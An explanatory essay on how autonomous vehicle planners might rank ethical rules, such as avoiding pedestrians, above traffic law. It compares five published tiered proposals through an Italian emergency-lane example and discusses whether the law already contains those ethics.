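# Ranking ethical rules above traffic law in autonomous vehicles

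## Why traffic law alone does not tell a vehicle how to drive

An autonomous vehicle has an automated driving system that does all the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. Like any other vehicle, it has to obey traffic law. But traffic rules can conflict, and sometimes a rule forbids the only manoeuvre that would prevent an injury. Some engineers, philosophers and lawyers therefore propose ranking driving rules, often including ethical rules that can outweigh traffic law.

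Glavaničová and Pascucci (2021), in *Correctness and Completeness of Programming Instructions for Traffic Circulation*, give an example set in Italy. A pedestrian starts to cross a road where there is no zebra crossing, without giving way to an approaching car. The driver sees the pedestrian and realises that the only way to miss them is to move briefly into the emergency lane. Article 190(5) of the Italian Highway Code forbids the pedestrian from crossing this way. Article 141(2) requires drivers to keep control of the vehicle and be able to stop in front of any foreseeable obstacle. Glavaničová and Pascucci infer from this a duty not to hit pedestrians, even those who are breaking the rules. But the law also bans driving in the emergency lane, for which they cite Article 3(15). The ban has an exception for emergency stops, which applies only when the driver has fallen ill or the vehicle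 has broken down, so it does not cover moving into the lane to avoid a pedestrian.

Few human drivers could cite any of these articles, but drivers know without being told that a life matters more than a lane marking, so they swerve. A vehicle applies that priority only if someone has programmed it to. Encoding the highway code is not enough, because its articles are not ranked, and a program that gave them all equal force would have no basis for choosing the emergency lane.

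### What a planner does, and when its makers decide

The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes the usual division of planning into three steps. Route planning finds the way from start to destination, behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre, such as following, changing lanes or yielding, and trajectory planning works out the exact path and speeds for that manoeuvre. Trajectory planning normally minimises an objective function over the planning period, while keeping the vehicle within its physical limits and out of occupied space. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists distance, passenger comfort, safety, energy use and collision probability among the things that such a function can include.

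The small research planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) illustrates this, though Wang built it to study traffic forecasts and had no ethical purpose in mind. It generates candidate trajectories (paths with speeds) for the next six seconds by combining seven accelerations, from braking at 4 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s², with three positions across the lane (the centre and 0.75 metres to either side). It rejects candidates that exceed limits on such things as speed and curvature or that leave the permitted part of the map, keeps at most 40, and chooses the one with the lowest score. A predicted collision adds 100 points. Coming within four metres of another road user adds up to 10, depending on how close and for how long. Rough acceleration or steering also adds points, and every 50 metres of progress subtracts one.

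Suppose one candidate passes a cyclist at one metre for one of the six seconds and otherwise keeps at least four metres from everybody. The penalty is about 0.94 points, which is what the vehicle would gain from 47 metres of progress. The score therefore trades the cyclist's margin against the passenger's journey at a fixed rate, which Wang set before the planner was given any scene.

In the Italian example, the same planner, with offsets of 0.75 metres, could propose the emergency lane only if the map offered that lane as a route. If the mapmaker left the lane out of the permitted area, that choice would decide the outcome, quite possibly without the mapmaker realising it. The planner would reject the swerve before scoring anything, then pick the best of the candidates that hit the pedestrian.

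When a planner learns from data, its developers still have to settle priorities in advance, but they do so in a different part of the system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, trains its driving software with rewards and penalties in simulation and releases a new version only after a safety review. On the road, a separate layer of software verifies the trajectories that the learned model generates. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks each one against physical limits and traffic laws and works as a "hard backstop" against violations and collisions. The post does not state which of the two takes priority when every trajectory either breaks a law or hits someone. Waymo may well have such a ranking, but it needs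 one before a vehicle faces that situation.

An autonomous vehicle can sometimes ask a person for help. Waymo's remote staff supply context and suggestions while the automated system keeps driving, according to *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. The article also describes a case from Austin, Texas, in January 2026, in which a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus, consulted a remote operator, received wrong information and drove past the bus. Remote help can therefore be wrong, and it takes time that a vehicle does not have when it must swerve around a pedestrian.

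*Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) draws on a project with more than 50 interviews about self-driving technology. One computer scientist at a self-driving company objected that the law is incomplete and that people often work out who was liable only after a crash: "you cannot work like this in a robotic car. Tell me in advance!"

Much of what keeps traffic orderly was never meant to be specified in advance. The British Highway Code separates what drivers "must" do, which is law, from what they "should" do, which is advice, although ignoring the advice can count against a driver in court. It also requires drivers to judge how fast the conditions allow them to go. Drivers also follow habits and courtesies that are not written down. In an earlier survey that Tennant and colleagues cite, 88% of 8,971 respondents in 15 countries agreed that "there are unwritten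 rules".

Manufacturers now also face consequences for a wrong guess. Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the manufacturer "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior" (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). If the manufacturer cannot correct it, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke the operating permit (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*). Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to document in advance any good reason for their vehicles to break a rule.

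### Three kinds of conflict

Traffic rules can conflict with each other. The Highway Code expects drivers to let an ambulance pass and also tells them to avoid mounting the kerb. If an ambulance comes up behind a car in a narrow street and the kerb is the only place to go, the driver cannot follow both rules. Tennant and colleagues use this case to show that drivers must sometimes make a judgement that may involve breaking a rule.

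An ethical rule here means one that protects people directly, whether or not it appears in the highway code. Such a rule can conflict with a traffic rule when, for example, a van is parked half in the lane, with its driver unloading from the side door, on a road with a solid centre line that vehicles may not cross. A car that stays in its lane passes within arm's length of the driver, while crossing the line would leave plenty of room but break the traffic rule. Stopping behind the van would keep both rules but block the street, perhaps for a quarter of an hour, so a vehicle that always did this would be a nuisance to other road users.

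Ethical rules can conflict with each other in situations that traffic law does not settle. When a car overtakes a cyclist while another car approaches, giving the cyclist more room leaves less room for the oncoming car. The cyclist and the people in the oncoming car both have a claim not to be put at risk, and traffic law allows a range of positions between them. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that autonomous vehicles distribute risk among road users in this way in regular traffic, either explicitly or implicitly, and that a simple policy of braking does not avoid the question. Sudden braking, for example, shifts some of the risk to whoever is driving behind.

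The border between the first two kinds is not sharp. Glavaničová and Pascucci derive the duty to spare the pedestrian from an article of the highway code, so their example could be described as a clash between two traffic rules. They treat it as a clash between a traffic convention and an ethical principle, because the code states such principles only in very general terms, if at all, and does not rank them above its other rules. The classification matters because someone who treats the protection of life as part of traffic law may see no need for a separate set of ethical rules, and will look for the answer in the law's own exceptions.

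The scene can also become the third kind if a stranded motorist is standing beside a broken-down car in the emergency lane. Swerving would then move the danger from one person to another, so ranking lives above lane markings no longer helps determine whether to swerve.

One response to these conflicts is to write better traffic law. Tennant and colleagues report a 2019 proposal by McDermid and colleagues for a "Digital Highway Code", a complete and machine-readable set of traffic laws and driving conventions. It would specify when a vehicle may cross the centre line to get around an obstruction, whether it may mount the pavement, and when it may drive through defective traffic lights. Such a code would resolve many conflicts of the first kind and some of the second. The code is unlikely ever to be complete, because situations it does not cover will keep arising. One of the project's interviewees,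 a machine learning researcher, remarked that the driver's handbook has nothing about people who cross the street on a skateboard. Each written exception also ranks one consideration above another. A clause that lets vehicles cross the solid line to pass an obstruction puts the flow of traffic above the rule against crossing the line in that situation. Legislators who write many such clauses may rank the rules inconsistently.

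### Tiers, priority orders and overrides

The alternative is to rank the rules openly. A tier is a group of rules that share a rank, such as ethical rules, traffic law or passenger comfort. A priority order determines which rule or tier takes precedence when the vehicle cannot follow both. An override occurs when the vehicle sets aside the lower-ranked rule to follow the higher-ranked one.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts rules of the road and local expectations of reasonable driving into ranked classes. The software first looks for a way to satisfy all of them. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest class and tries again, continuing up the ranking until it finds one.

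In the Italian example, this method could use three tiers, with people's safety at the top, traffic law in the middle and comfort at the bottom. No trajectory satisfies all three, so the software first drops comfort, which permits the hardest braking the tyres allow. The example assumes that the car still cannot stop in time, so the software next drops the ban on the emergency lane, finds a trajectory that misses the pedestrian and stops searching. If hard braking had been enough, the car would have stayed in its lane and obeyed the traffic rule. An ethical tier above traffic law is therefore narrower than a general licence to break the law for good causes. How narrow depends on which rules are in the top tier. If "get the passenger to work on time" were one of them, the car would use the emergency lane whenever traffic would otherwise make the passenger late.

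Ranking ethical rules above traffic law in the software determines only what the vehicle will do. A court may still find that the vehicle committed an offence.

### Why most of these conflicts are ordinary driving

Public discussion of ethics and autonomous vehicles has focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose which people will die. A vehicle faces that choice only when it is too late to avoid a crash but still early enough to steer reliably into one person and away from another, which takes an unlucky combination of speed, distance and grip. This can happen, and unavoidable harm needs its own ranking, but situations like those with the van and the ambulance occur every day.

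The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in an article for general readers, argues that mundane situations raise the really hard questions and that extreme ones are a distraction. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that existing ethical models often concentrate on rare situations, while vehicles increasingly meet everyday ones in which people's interests conflict and no option is clearly best. Scale strengthens their case, because a planner with the wrong setting leaves cyclists too little room in every vehicle that runs the software, whereas a human driver's mistake is confined to one vehicle. Waymo's fleet alone has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

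The best-known real cases involve emergency services. Centrum.cz reports that on March 1, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin. The ambulance had to take another route, and a police officer then drove the taxi into a garage. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that the San Francisco Fire Department has complained repeatedly about driverless cars in emergency zones, and that Waymo vehicles stalled and blocked intersections in the city during a blackout in December. These accounts show that the problem recurs, but they give no cause, so they do not show that a bad priority order was responsible. A car that fails to recognise a siren, for example, will block an ambulance however its rules are ranked.

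### What a builder or a judge of such a system has to settle

Anyone who builds a tiered system, or has to decide whether to trust one, faces a series of questions, and the later questions depend on the earlier ones.

1. Which tiers are there, and which one wins? Glavaničová and Pascucci propose two levels, with fundamental ethical principles always above traffic conventions, but other proposals divide the rules differently.
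2. When exactly may the vehicle break a traffic rule? "The only way to avoid the pedestrian" sounds exact until one asks how sure the planner must be that braking will not do.
3. Does the law in force accept those conditions?
4. How should the vehicle rank harms when every trajectory hurts someone, as with the stranded motorist in the emergency lane?
5. Who sets the order? Manufacturers do it by default, since they write the software, and it is not obvious that they should.
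6. How does one write the rules as measurements? A planner cannot use "leave enough room" until somebody has turned it into metres and seconds, and it has to know how bad a small violation is compared with a large one.
7. Can a planner find a manoeuvre that respects the ranking in the fraction of a second that it has?
8. Does the finished vehicle follow the intended order? Developers have to test this before release. After a crash, investigators need to find out whether the order was wrong or the vehicle failed to follow it.

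## Choosing the tiers and deciding which one wins

In the Italian example, three tiers were enough to get the car into the emergency lane, but a builder could have divided the rules in many other ways. Under five proposals published between 2015 and 2023, a car may break a traffic rule to save the pedestrian. The proposals differ on what else can justify breaking one, and on whether the content of the top tier should come from ethics, the law or a public decision.

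### Collisions above traffic law

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2015) approach the problem as control engineers and match two planning tools to two traditions in ethics. The first tool is a cost function, a score that the planner tries to minimise. It resembles consequentialism, in which whether an act is right depends on its results. The second is a constraint, a limit that the planner may not cross even to lower the cost. It resembles deontology, in which whether an act is right depends on whether it keeps to a rule or duty.

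They make collision avoidance a constraint. A designer could instead price a collision with a pedestrian at a million times the price of a sharp turn, but costs that far apart can make the mathematics unstable and produce erratic commands. The price would also obscure a priority that ought to be plain. For the constraints themselves, Gerdes and Thornton borrow from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots must protect people first, obey them second and protect themselves third. The result is an order of collisions to avoid:

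1. The vehicle should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless it has to in order to keep the first rule.
3. It should not hit anything else, unless it has to in order to keep the first or second rule.

Gerdes and Thornton restate Asimov's first law in terms of collisions instead of harm because a vehicle has no good way to estimate harm. Its sensors can usually tell a cyclist from a car, but they may miss the cyclist's posture or which way they are facing, so a precise forecast of injuries would rest on guesses. The simpler rules sometimes give a worse result. For instance, a vehicle might cause a great deal of property damage to spare a pedestrian a bruise. Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept this in return for vehicles that clearly put human life first.

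Gerdes and Thornton state the obvious fourth rule, to obey traffic law unless doing so conflicts with the first three, but they question it. Human drivers roll through stop signs, go slightly over the speed limit and cross the centre line to get around a double-parked car. A vehicle that did none of these things could slow everyone else down, and people might not accept it. They therefore lean towards treating traffic law as a cost, which the planner weighs against progress, while collision avoidance stays a constraint. They admit that a robot programmed to bend the law is "somewhat unsettling".

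In their simulations, a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder meets an obstacle that blocks its lane. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and cannot continue, which leaves a bigger obstacle for the next driver. If the boundaries are costs, the car passes on the left when overtaking is legal there and nobody is coming, and it can use the shoulder when it cannot see far enough ahead. The obstacle never puts anyone in danger, since the car could stay where it is. The car would therefore break traffic law only to avoid a collision if the law were a fourth constraint, but it would also do so to continue the trip if the law were a cost.

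The constraints can also conflict with each other, and the planner must still act when no trajectory satisfies them all. Gerdes and Thornton propose turning the constraints into very high penalties in that case, with the highest penalty for hitting pedestrians and cyclists. This only approximates strict priority, in which no gain on a lower rule can make up for any loss on a higher one. The approximation works as long as the engineers set the penalties far enough apart.

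### Ethical principles above traffic conventions

Glavaničová and Pascucci propose the simplest structure of the five, with only two levels. They argue that fundamental ethical principles should always override traffic conventions, whatever ethical theory one holds. It is hard to think of a serious theory that would rank obeying a lane marking above protecting a pedestrian.

A programmer cannot code something as general as "protect life", so Glavaničová and Pascucci divide the work. Experts first turn each principle into norms for specific circumstances. In the Italian example, the norm would require the vehicle to use the emergency lane if that is the only way to avoid a pedestrian it has detected. Programmers then encode the norms and their order, and are not accountable for the experts' mistakes.

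The rules in the upper level also need to be ranked against each other, since they could cover human life, private property, nature and cultural artefacts. Glavaničová and Pascucci follow the philosopher Shane Epting in letting this ranking vary from place to place, because an ancient city and a village beside a nature reserve have different things to protect. The car's behaviour also depends on which principles count as "fundamental". If protecting nature did, a car could cross a solid line to spare rare flowers on the verge. Glavaničová and Pascucci presumably do not intend this, since they mention that some ethical principles are not fundamental to traffic, but they give no test for telling which ones are.

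### Duty of care above the traffic code

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) takes its top tier from American law, under which drivers owe other road users a duty of care, meaning they must take reasonable care not to harm them. The vehicle must, in order of priority, keep its duty of care to everyone, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code. The second tier lets the vehicle break the code to avoid an imminent collision, subject to four conditions.

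Ranking care above avoiding harm matters when rescuing one person would endanger another. D'Amato and colleagues do not let the vehicle breach its duty to one road user to resolve a conflict with another. In their example, a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line and misses the pedestrian. If another vehicle is approaching in that lane, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, although it will hit the pedestrian.

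The third tier has separate rules for explicit and ambiguous laws. The vehicle obeys an explicit law, such as a speed limit, unless it has to avoid an imminent collision. Where a law uses words that call for judgement, such as "practicable" or "when safe to do so", the vehicle may choose a manoeuvre that helps it or others make progress, provided the risk is not unreasonable. For example, if the law lets drivers cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, the vehicle may treat a double-parked car as an obstruction and go around it. The vehicle has to wait if the law bans crossing the line without that exception.

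Gerdes also co-authored this proposal, so he has helped write two different answers to the question from 2015. D'Amato and colleagues no longer let the vehicle weigh an explicit traffic rule against progress. One reason is democratic control. If vehicles follow the traffic code, legislators can change how they drive by changing the code, but legislators lose some of that control if programmers choose which laws to follow. D'Amato and colleagues think a developer who believes a rule slows traffic without making it safer should raise it with the regulator. They acknowledge that their approach may make it harder for vehicles to get around.

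### An ethical goal function above the rules

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) doubt that any set of rules, however well ranked, can cover everything that happens on a road. As evidence, they cite a public consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which asked when an automated vehicle should be able to exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. The 178 respondents included vehicle manufacturers, police forces, law firms and private individuals. Most of those who answered thought that avoiding a collision could justify mounting the pavement as a last resort. A small majority would accept it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would accept it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never accept it. On speeding, some wanted no exceptions, while others would let a vehicle exceed the limit to finish overtaking,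 and one suggestion was to cap any speeding at 5 or 10 seconds.

The respondents chose to take part, so these proportions are a poor guide to public opinion, but they do show that informed people disagree about two quite simple rules. Reed and colleagues do not expect machine learning to solve this problem either. Serious crashes are too rare to provide enough examples, and learning from examples how to behave does not teach a system why people want it to behave that way.

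The proposed solution is an ethical goal function, a formula that scores outcomes by their value to society. Governments would set the function after consulting the public, and vehicles would have to optimise it. To decide whether to exceed a speed limit, a vehicle would calculate which speed scores highest, given the risk of a collision, the weather, road conditions and other road users' behaviour. Traffic rules would still guide ordinary driving, and the function would settle cases where those rules work badly. Manufacturers could still give their cars a comfortable or sporty character, but this would rank below both the function and the traffic rules. Countries could have different functions, and a vehicle might switch functions at the border.

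Reed and colleagues base the function on "augmented utilitarianism". A traditional utilitarian formula scores only the final outcome, while theirs would cover the whole event, including who acts, what they do and how observers see it. People could therefore mark a manoeuvre down for frightening someone on the pavement, even if nobody got hurt. Reed and colleagues also want governments to simulate the function's effects before enacting it, and to revise it as experience accumulates.

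Reed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had written such a function when they made the proposal. They also leave open whether it should apply all the time or only in exceptional situations, which are hard to define in advance. A formula would not remove the disagreement that the consultation revealed. People who would never let a car mount the pavement and people who would allow it to keep traffic moving would disagree about the weights in the formula instead. The advantage is that they would have to settle the matter in public before a crash.

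### A stack of moral theories

In *Brake or Drive*, Rakow and Schwammberger (2023) agree that legislators should develop an ethical goal function, and they rank other parties' values below it. Several parties would each specify a moral theory, an account of what makes an action right. The legislator's theory would have the highest priority and commit the vehicle to saving lives and avoiding injuries and damage. The manufacturer's would rank considerably lower. The vehicle could also consider its user's values, such as saving fuel or shortening the journey.

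Reed and colleagues are less willing to give users a say. They reject an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob", a control that would let the occupant set the car to favour its passengers, favour other people or treat everyone equally. They worry that a pedestrian could die because the occupant had chosen the selfish setting. Rakow and Schwammberger's stack avoids much of this problem, because the user's theory cannot override the legislator's and applies only to matters that the theories above it leave open.

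Traffic rules have no fixed place in the stack. Rakow and Schwammberger use the moral theories to interpret ambiguous rules and to resolve conflicts between rules. They think this is necessary both in emergencies, such as when a lorry is about to lose its load, and in ordinary driving. For example, a speed limit sets only a maximum, which leaves open the choice between using less fuel and arriving sooner, and they regard that choice as a moral one.

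On the road, the vehicle would sort its options into rough classes, from morally good to morally bad, and record its confidence in each classification. If it could not choose with enough confidence, it would return the decision to a person. Rakow and Schwammberger recognise that an emergency leaves no time for this. Gerdes and Thornton doubt whether even a driver on board could grasp the situation and take over quickly enough after doing other things.

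Much of the stack is still only planned. Rakow and Schwammberger leave combining partly contradictory theories to future work, and they expect many conflicts to fall into a grey area where the vehicle cannot decide. They also want designers to define which moral decisions a vehicle may make in which situations. An article on AIhub describes a later version of this idea, called value-aligned operational design domains. An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which a vehicle can drive safely. The later version adds ethical and social conditions to these functional ones.

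### The emergency lane under each order

The table sets out the five structures and what each one implies for the Italian car.

| Proposal | Tiers, highest first | What can override a traffic rule | When the car uses the emergency lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerdes and Thornton | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists; collisions with vehicles; collisions with objects; traffic law and progress, weighed as costs | Avoiding any collision, and sometimes progress | When it would otherwise hit the pedestrian |
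| Glavaničová and Pascucci | Fundamental ethical principles; traffic conventions | Any fundamental ethical principle | When it would otherwise hit the pedestrian |
| D'Amato and colleagues | Duty of care; active avoidance of harm; traffic code | Avoiding an imminent collision, if this endangers nobody else | When it cannot miss the pedestrian within its own lane and the emergency lane is clear |
| Reed and colleagues | Ethical goal function; traffic rules; manufacturer's preferences | A better score on the function | When swerving scores better than braking |
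| Rakow and Schwammberger | Legislator's moral theory; manufacturer's; user's | The highest theory that settles the conflict | When it is confident that swerving is morally better |

In the original scene, all five send the car into the emergency lane, as long as Reed and colleagues' function assigns a high value to life and Rakow and Schwammberger's car has high confidence in what it detects. Small changes to the scene lead to different actions across the five.

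Suppose first that the car could just pass the pedestrian inside its own lane, with 30 centimetres to spare. D'Amato and colleagues have the planner give up its normal safety margin around the pedestrian before it breaks the traffic code, so the car would stay in its lane and pass that closely. This would also satisfy Gerdes and Thornton's three rules, because the car hits nobody. Under Glavaničová and Pascucci's approach, the car would stay in its lane if the experts had written a norm only against hitting pedestrians, but it would move into the emergency lane if the norm were against endangering them. Most people would probably want the car to swerve, since the emergency lane is empty and the pedestrian could easily take another step. Putting people in the top tier therefore protects them from near misses only if that tier also has a rule about distance.

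Suppose a goal function gives a penalty of 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and 1 point for driving in the emergency lane, and the lane is clear, so swerving carries no other risk. If braking leaves a 30% chance of hitting the pedestrian, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 points, against 1 point for swerving, so the car swerves. If braking leaves a one-in-2,000 chance, the expected penalty is half a point, so the car stays in its lane. The two options are equal at one in 1,000. A strict priority of life over traffic law, applied to probabilities, has no such threshold and would send the car into the emergency lane to avoid even a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the pedestrian. Glavaničová and Pascucci avoid this by calling for the swerve only when there is no other way to miss the pedestrian, but the planner then needs a cutoff below which a risk counts as none.

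Finally, suppose a broken-down car with people inside is in the emergency lane. Both proposals put people above traffic law, but they lead to different victims. Gerdes and Thornton rank pedestrians above vehicles, so the autonomous car would swerve and hit the broken-down one. D'Amato and colleagues would have it brake in its own lane and hit the pedestrian, because the people in the other car were not involved in the original conflict.

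### Orders that change with the situation

Newer work tends to use more groups of rules and a less fixed order. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving software, sorts rules into groups that include safety-critical rules, road compliance, rules that make traffic safer and smoother, rules that make the vehicle easier for others to read, and passenger comfort. What Glavaničová and Pascucci call ethics appears here largely as safety. Every rule in a higher-ranked group takes precedence over every rule in a lower-ranked one. The order can change with the context. For example, an ambulance on duty may put progress above road compliance and drive against traffic. Grouping makes such changes practical because a designer can move a whole group at once instead of reordering every pair of rules.

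*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) moves further from fixed tiers by proposing a supervisor that checks whether the vehicle's behaviour fits the reasons of the people affected. These reasons include safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance with traffic regulations, so obeying the law becomes one reason among several. This approach suits everyday conflicts in which nobody is in danger, but other drivers and legislators would find it harder to predict when the vehicle will break a rule than they would with a fixed order.

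### Whether the law already contains the ethics

All of these proposals assume that a higher tier may have to overrule traffic law. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, a 2017 case study of Dutch law, Prakken questions whether there is much to overrule. He argues that legal and ethical requirements for autonomous vehicles "almost completely coincide" because both derive from the same two values, safe and efficient traffic.

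The structure of Dutch law supports Prakken. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or to impede traffic. The detailed rules, such as those on lanes and right of way, are mostly in a separate regulation that ranks below the Act. Prakken therefore reads Article 5 as an implicit exception to every detailed rule, so drivers should not follow a rule when doing so would cause danger. Dutch law has two tiers of its own, with safety in the upper one. The law also lets drivers use the hard shoulder of a motorway in an emergency, and on a Dutch motorway that exception might cover the swerve around the pedestrian. For cases that no written exception covers, Prakken points to a general principle that people may break a criminal provision to protect a legitimate interest. His example is a driver who goes safely through a red light to get an injured person to hospital.

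D'Amato and colleagues make the same argument about the United States. The traffic code is only part of the law, which also includes the duty of care, court decisions and the necessity defence, in which a driver admits an offence but claims it was the only reasonable way to avoid a greater harm. Sometimes the driver does not need a defence. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court found that leaving a lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed is not an offence if it is prudent. British law has a similar exception to one of the two rules that Reed and colleagues chose to illustrate their case. The Road Traffic Act 1988 bans driving on footpaths, but a court may not convict a driver who proves they did it to save a life.

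Designers can write an ethical tier above the law or an exception within it, and the choice may also make no difference to the vehicle's behaviour. Prakken explains that software can turn a ranking into a list of explicit exceptions. For example, ranking a rule against hitting pedestrians above a rule against driving in the emergency lane gives the same result as a single rule that bans driving in the lane except where this is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, similarly notes that in a rulebook, which is a ranked set of rules, an ethical rule effectively adds an exception to any legal rule it outranks.

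The objection is therefore largely right about the pedestrian in front of the Italian car, since Glavaničová and Pascucci themselves find the duty to avoid the pedestrian in the highway code. The remaining question is whether a separate ethical tier would ever make a vehicle behave differently from one that followed the whole law.

D'Amato and colleagues describe a possible case of ethics going beyond the law. A vehicle drives too fast past a row of parked cars and then has to cross a solid line to avoid a child who runs out between them. The necessity defence normally fails if the defendant created the danger, so a court might refuse it, but D'Amato and colleagues say the vehicle should still avoid the child because that is the ethical outcome. However, the law does not require the vehicle to hit the child. The duty of care still applies, and injuring the child would be a far more serious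 matter than crossing the line, so a planner that simply tried to commit the smallest offence would also swerve. The case therefore shows that a vehicle should not base its decision on whether it will have a defence afterwards, but not that the law and ethics recommend different manoeuvres.

Harmless violations are a better test of Prakken's claim that law and ethics almost completely coincide. He accepts that some illegal driving is socially acceptable, such as keeping up with a queue of cars that are all slightly over the speed limit, or passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is illegal but nobody is coming. He concludes that a vehicle's behaviour should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", because other considerations sometimes outweigh the legal ones. This is hard to reconcile with his claim. It would be easier if Article 5, which also forbids drivers to impede traffic,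 excused passing the stationary vehicle, but he calls that manoeuvre illegal, so he does not seem to think that Article 5 covers it.

Experts have also been willing to set the law aside when no collision is imminent. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the study by Suryana and colleagues, analysed experts' reasons for what a vehicle should do, using overtaking a cyclist as the test case. The experts often treated obeying the rules as important only when it did not conflict with other goals, such as traffic flow or safety in the situation at hand. The study recommends that vehicles obey the law by default, but that they be allowed to depart from it for comfort, efficiency or the environment if they fully maintain safety. Considerations that most tiered systems rank lowest could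 then override traffic law. The necessity defence would not cover these departures, since nobody is about to suffer a greater harm.

D'Amato and colleagues would have the vehicle wait behind the cyclist if an explicit rule required it, and they answer the experts that developers should ask regulators to change the rule. This is a good answer where regulators respond, because every manufacturer gets the same rule and the public has a say, but it does little for the drivers stuck behind the vehicle in the meantime. An ethical tier that includes efficiency would produce different behaviour from current law.

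Some ethical choices are between options that are all legal, such as Rakow and Schwammberger's choice between fuel and time, or how to divide road space between a cyclist and an oncoming car. Prakken's two values do not settle the first, because saving fuel makes traffic neither safer nor more efficient in his sense. But these choices don't justify an ethical tier above traffic law, because a tier that only chooses among lawful trajectories can rank below the law.

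The law and some ethical tiers differ most clearly when the vehicle could reduce the total harm by hurting someone who was not in danger. A goal function that counted every life equally might send a car into one person to save two. D'Amato and colleagues find nothing in the traffic code or in appeal decisions that obliges a driver to make this calculation, and they rule it out. They justify this by describing the law as a social contract, under which a driver's only ethical duties are the legal ones. A utilitarian would reject that premise, so the argument shows that the law covers all of a driver's ethical duties only if one already accepts the social contract theory.

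D'Amato and colleagues also make their top tier stricter than the law they cite. Florida's version of the necessity defence compares the harm the defendant avoided with the harm the defendant caused, which suggests that a driver might be excused for causing a small harm to prevent a large one. They say they have chosen a strict interpretation, under which the vehicle may never breach its duty to one person to benefit another. They cite in support the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued that it is wrong to violate one person's rights for the sake of a better overall result. This may well be the right choice, and it is certainly easier to program than a comparison of injuries. But it is a moral choice between two readings of the law, and another developer could choose the other reading.

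The law also leaves much of its ethics to human judgement, through words such as "reasonable" and "due care". Prakken concedes that software cannot reliably apply a clause as broad as "causing danger", and he suggests that government and industry agree on standards that turn such clauses into specific behaviour. Whoever writes those standards will face many of the same questions as the designers of an ethical tier, including how close is too close and how much risk justifies crossing a line. If they present their answers as interpretations of the law, a court that reads the law differently can correct them. A manufacturer that puts its answers in a separate ethical tier may find them easier to explain to the public, but it would have a weaker claim that anyone had authorised them.

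## Setting the conditions for breaking a traffic rule

"Break the law only when you must" is a reasonable instruction for a person, but a vehicle needs a test that its software can run many times a second on whatever the sensors report. D'Amato and colleagues provide one for their second tier, which lets the vehicle break the traffic code to avoid a collision. They modelled it on the necessity defence. The vehicle may set aside a specific traffic rule when all four of these conditions hold:

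1. Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or to make it less severe.
2. No manoeuvre within the traffic rules would avoid the collision.
3. The system predicts that obeying the rule would do greater harm.
4. Breaking the rule does not breach the duty of care to another road user.

To apply the condition about greater harm, D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however severe, so a swerve that hits nobody always does less harm than a crash. This avoids the forecast of injuries that the condition seems to require, which no vehicle can make reliably. The approach is easy to program but rather blunt. They explain the principle in terms of harm to people, yet their planner also treats animals and falling objects as hazards. Read literally, the conditions would let a vehicle cross a solid line to avoid hitting a wheelie bin. A developer who wants to allow such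 exceptions only to protect people would have to add that restriction.

The protection for third parties closely resembles a rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's mathematical model of safe driving. As *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) lists it, the rule requires a vehicle to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. According to D'Amato and colleagues, RSS does not specifically consider cases where avoiding harm means breaking the traffic code, and their other conditions cover those cases.

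### Three distances around the vehicle

"Imminent" and "breach" still need numbers. D'Amato and colleagues supply them by drawing three envelopes around the vehicle, one inside another.

The innermost zone is the collision envelope. In principle its edge is the vehicle's bodywork, but engineers may add a buffer because sensors cannot locate an object exactly. A collision counts as imminent when the planner predicts that something will enter this envelope.

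The duty-of-care envelope is larger and marks the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care towards another road user. That distance depends on how hard the vehicle can brake and steer on the current surface, what other people can reasonably be expected to do, and the traffic code. It may grow with speed or in bad weather, and it may differ between a pedestrian and a car.

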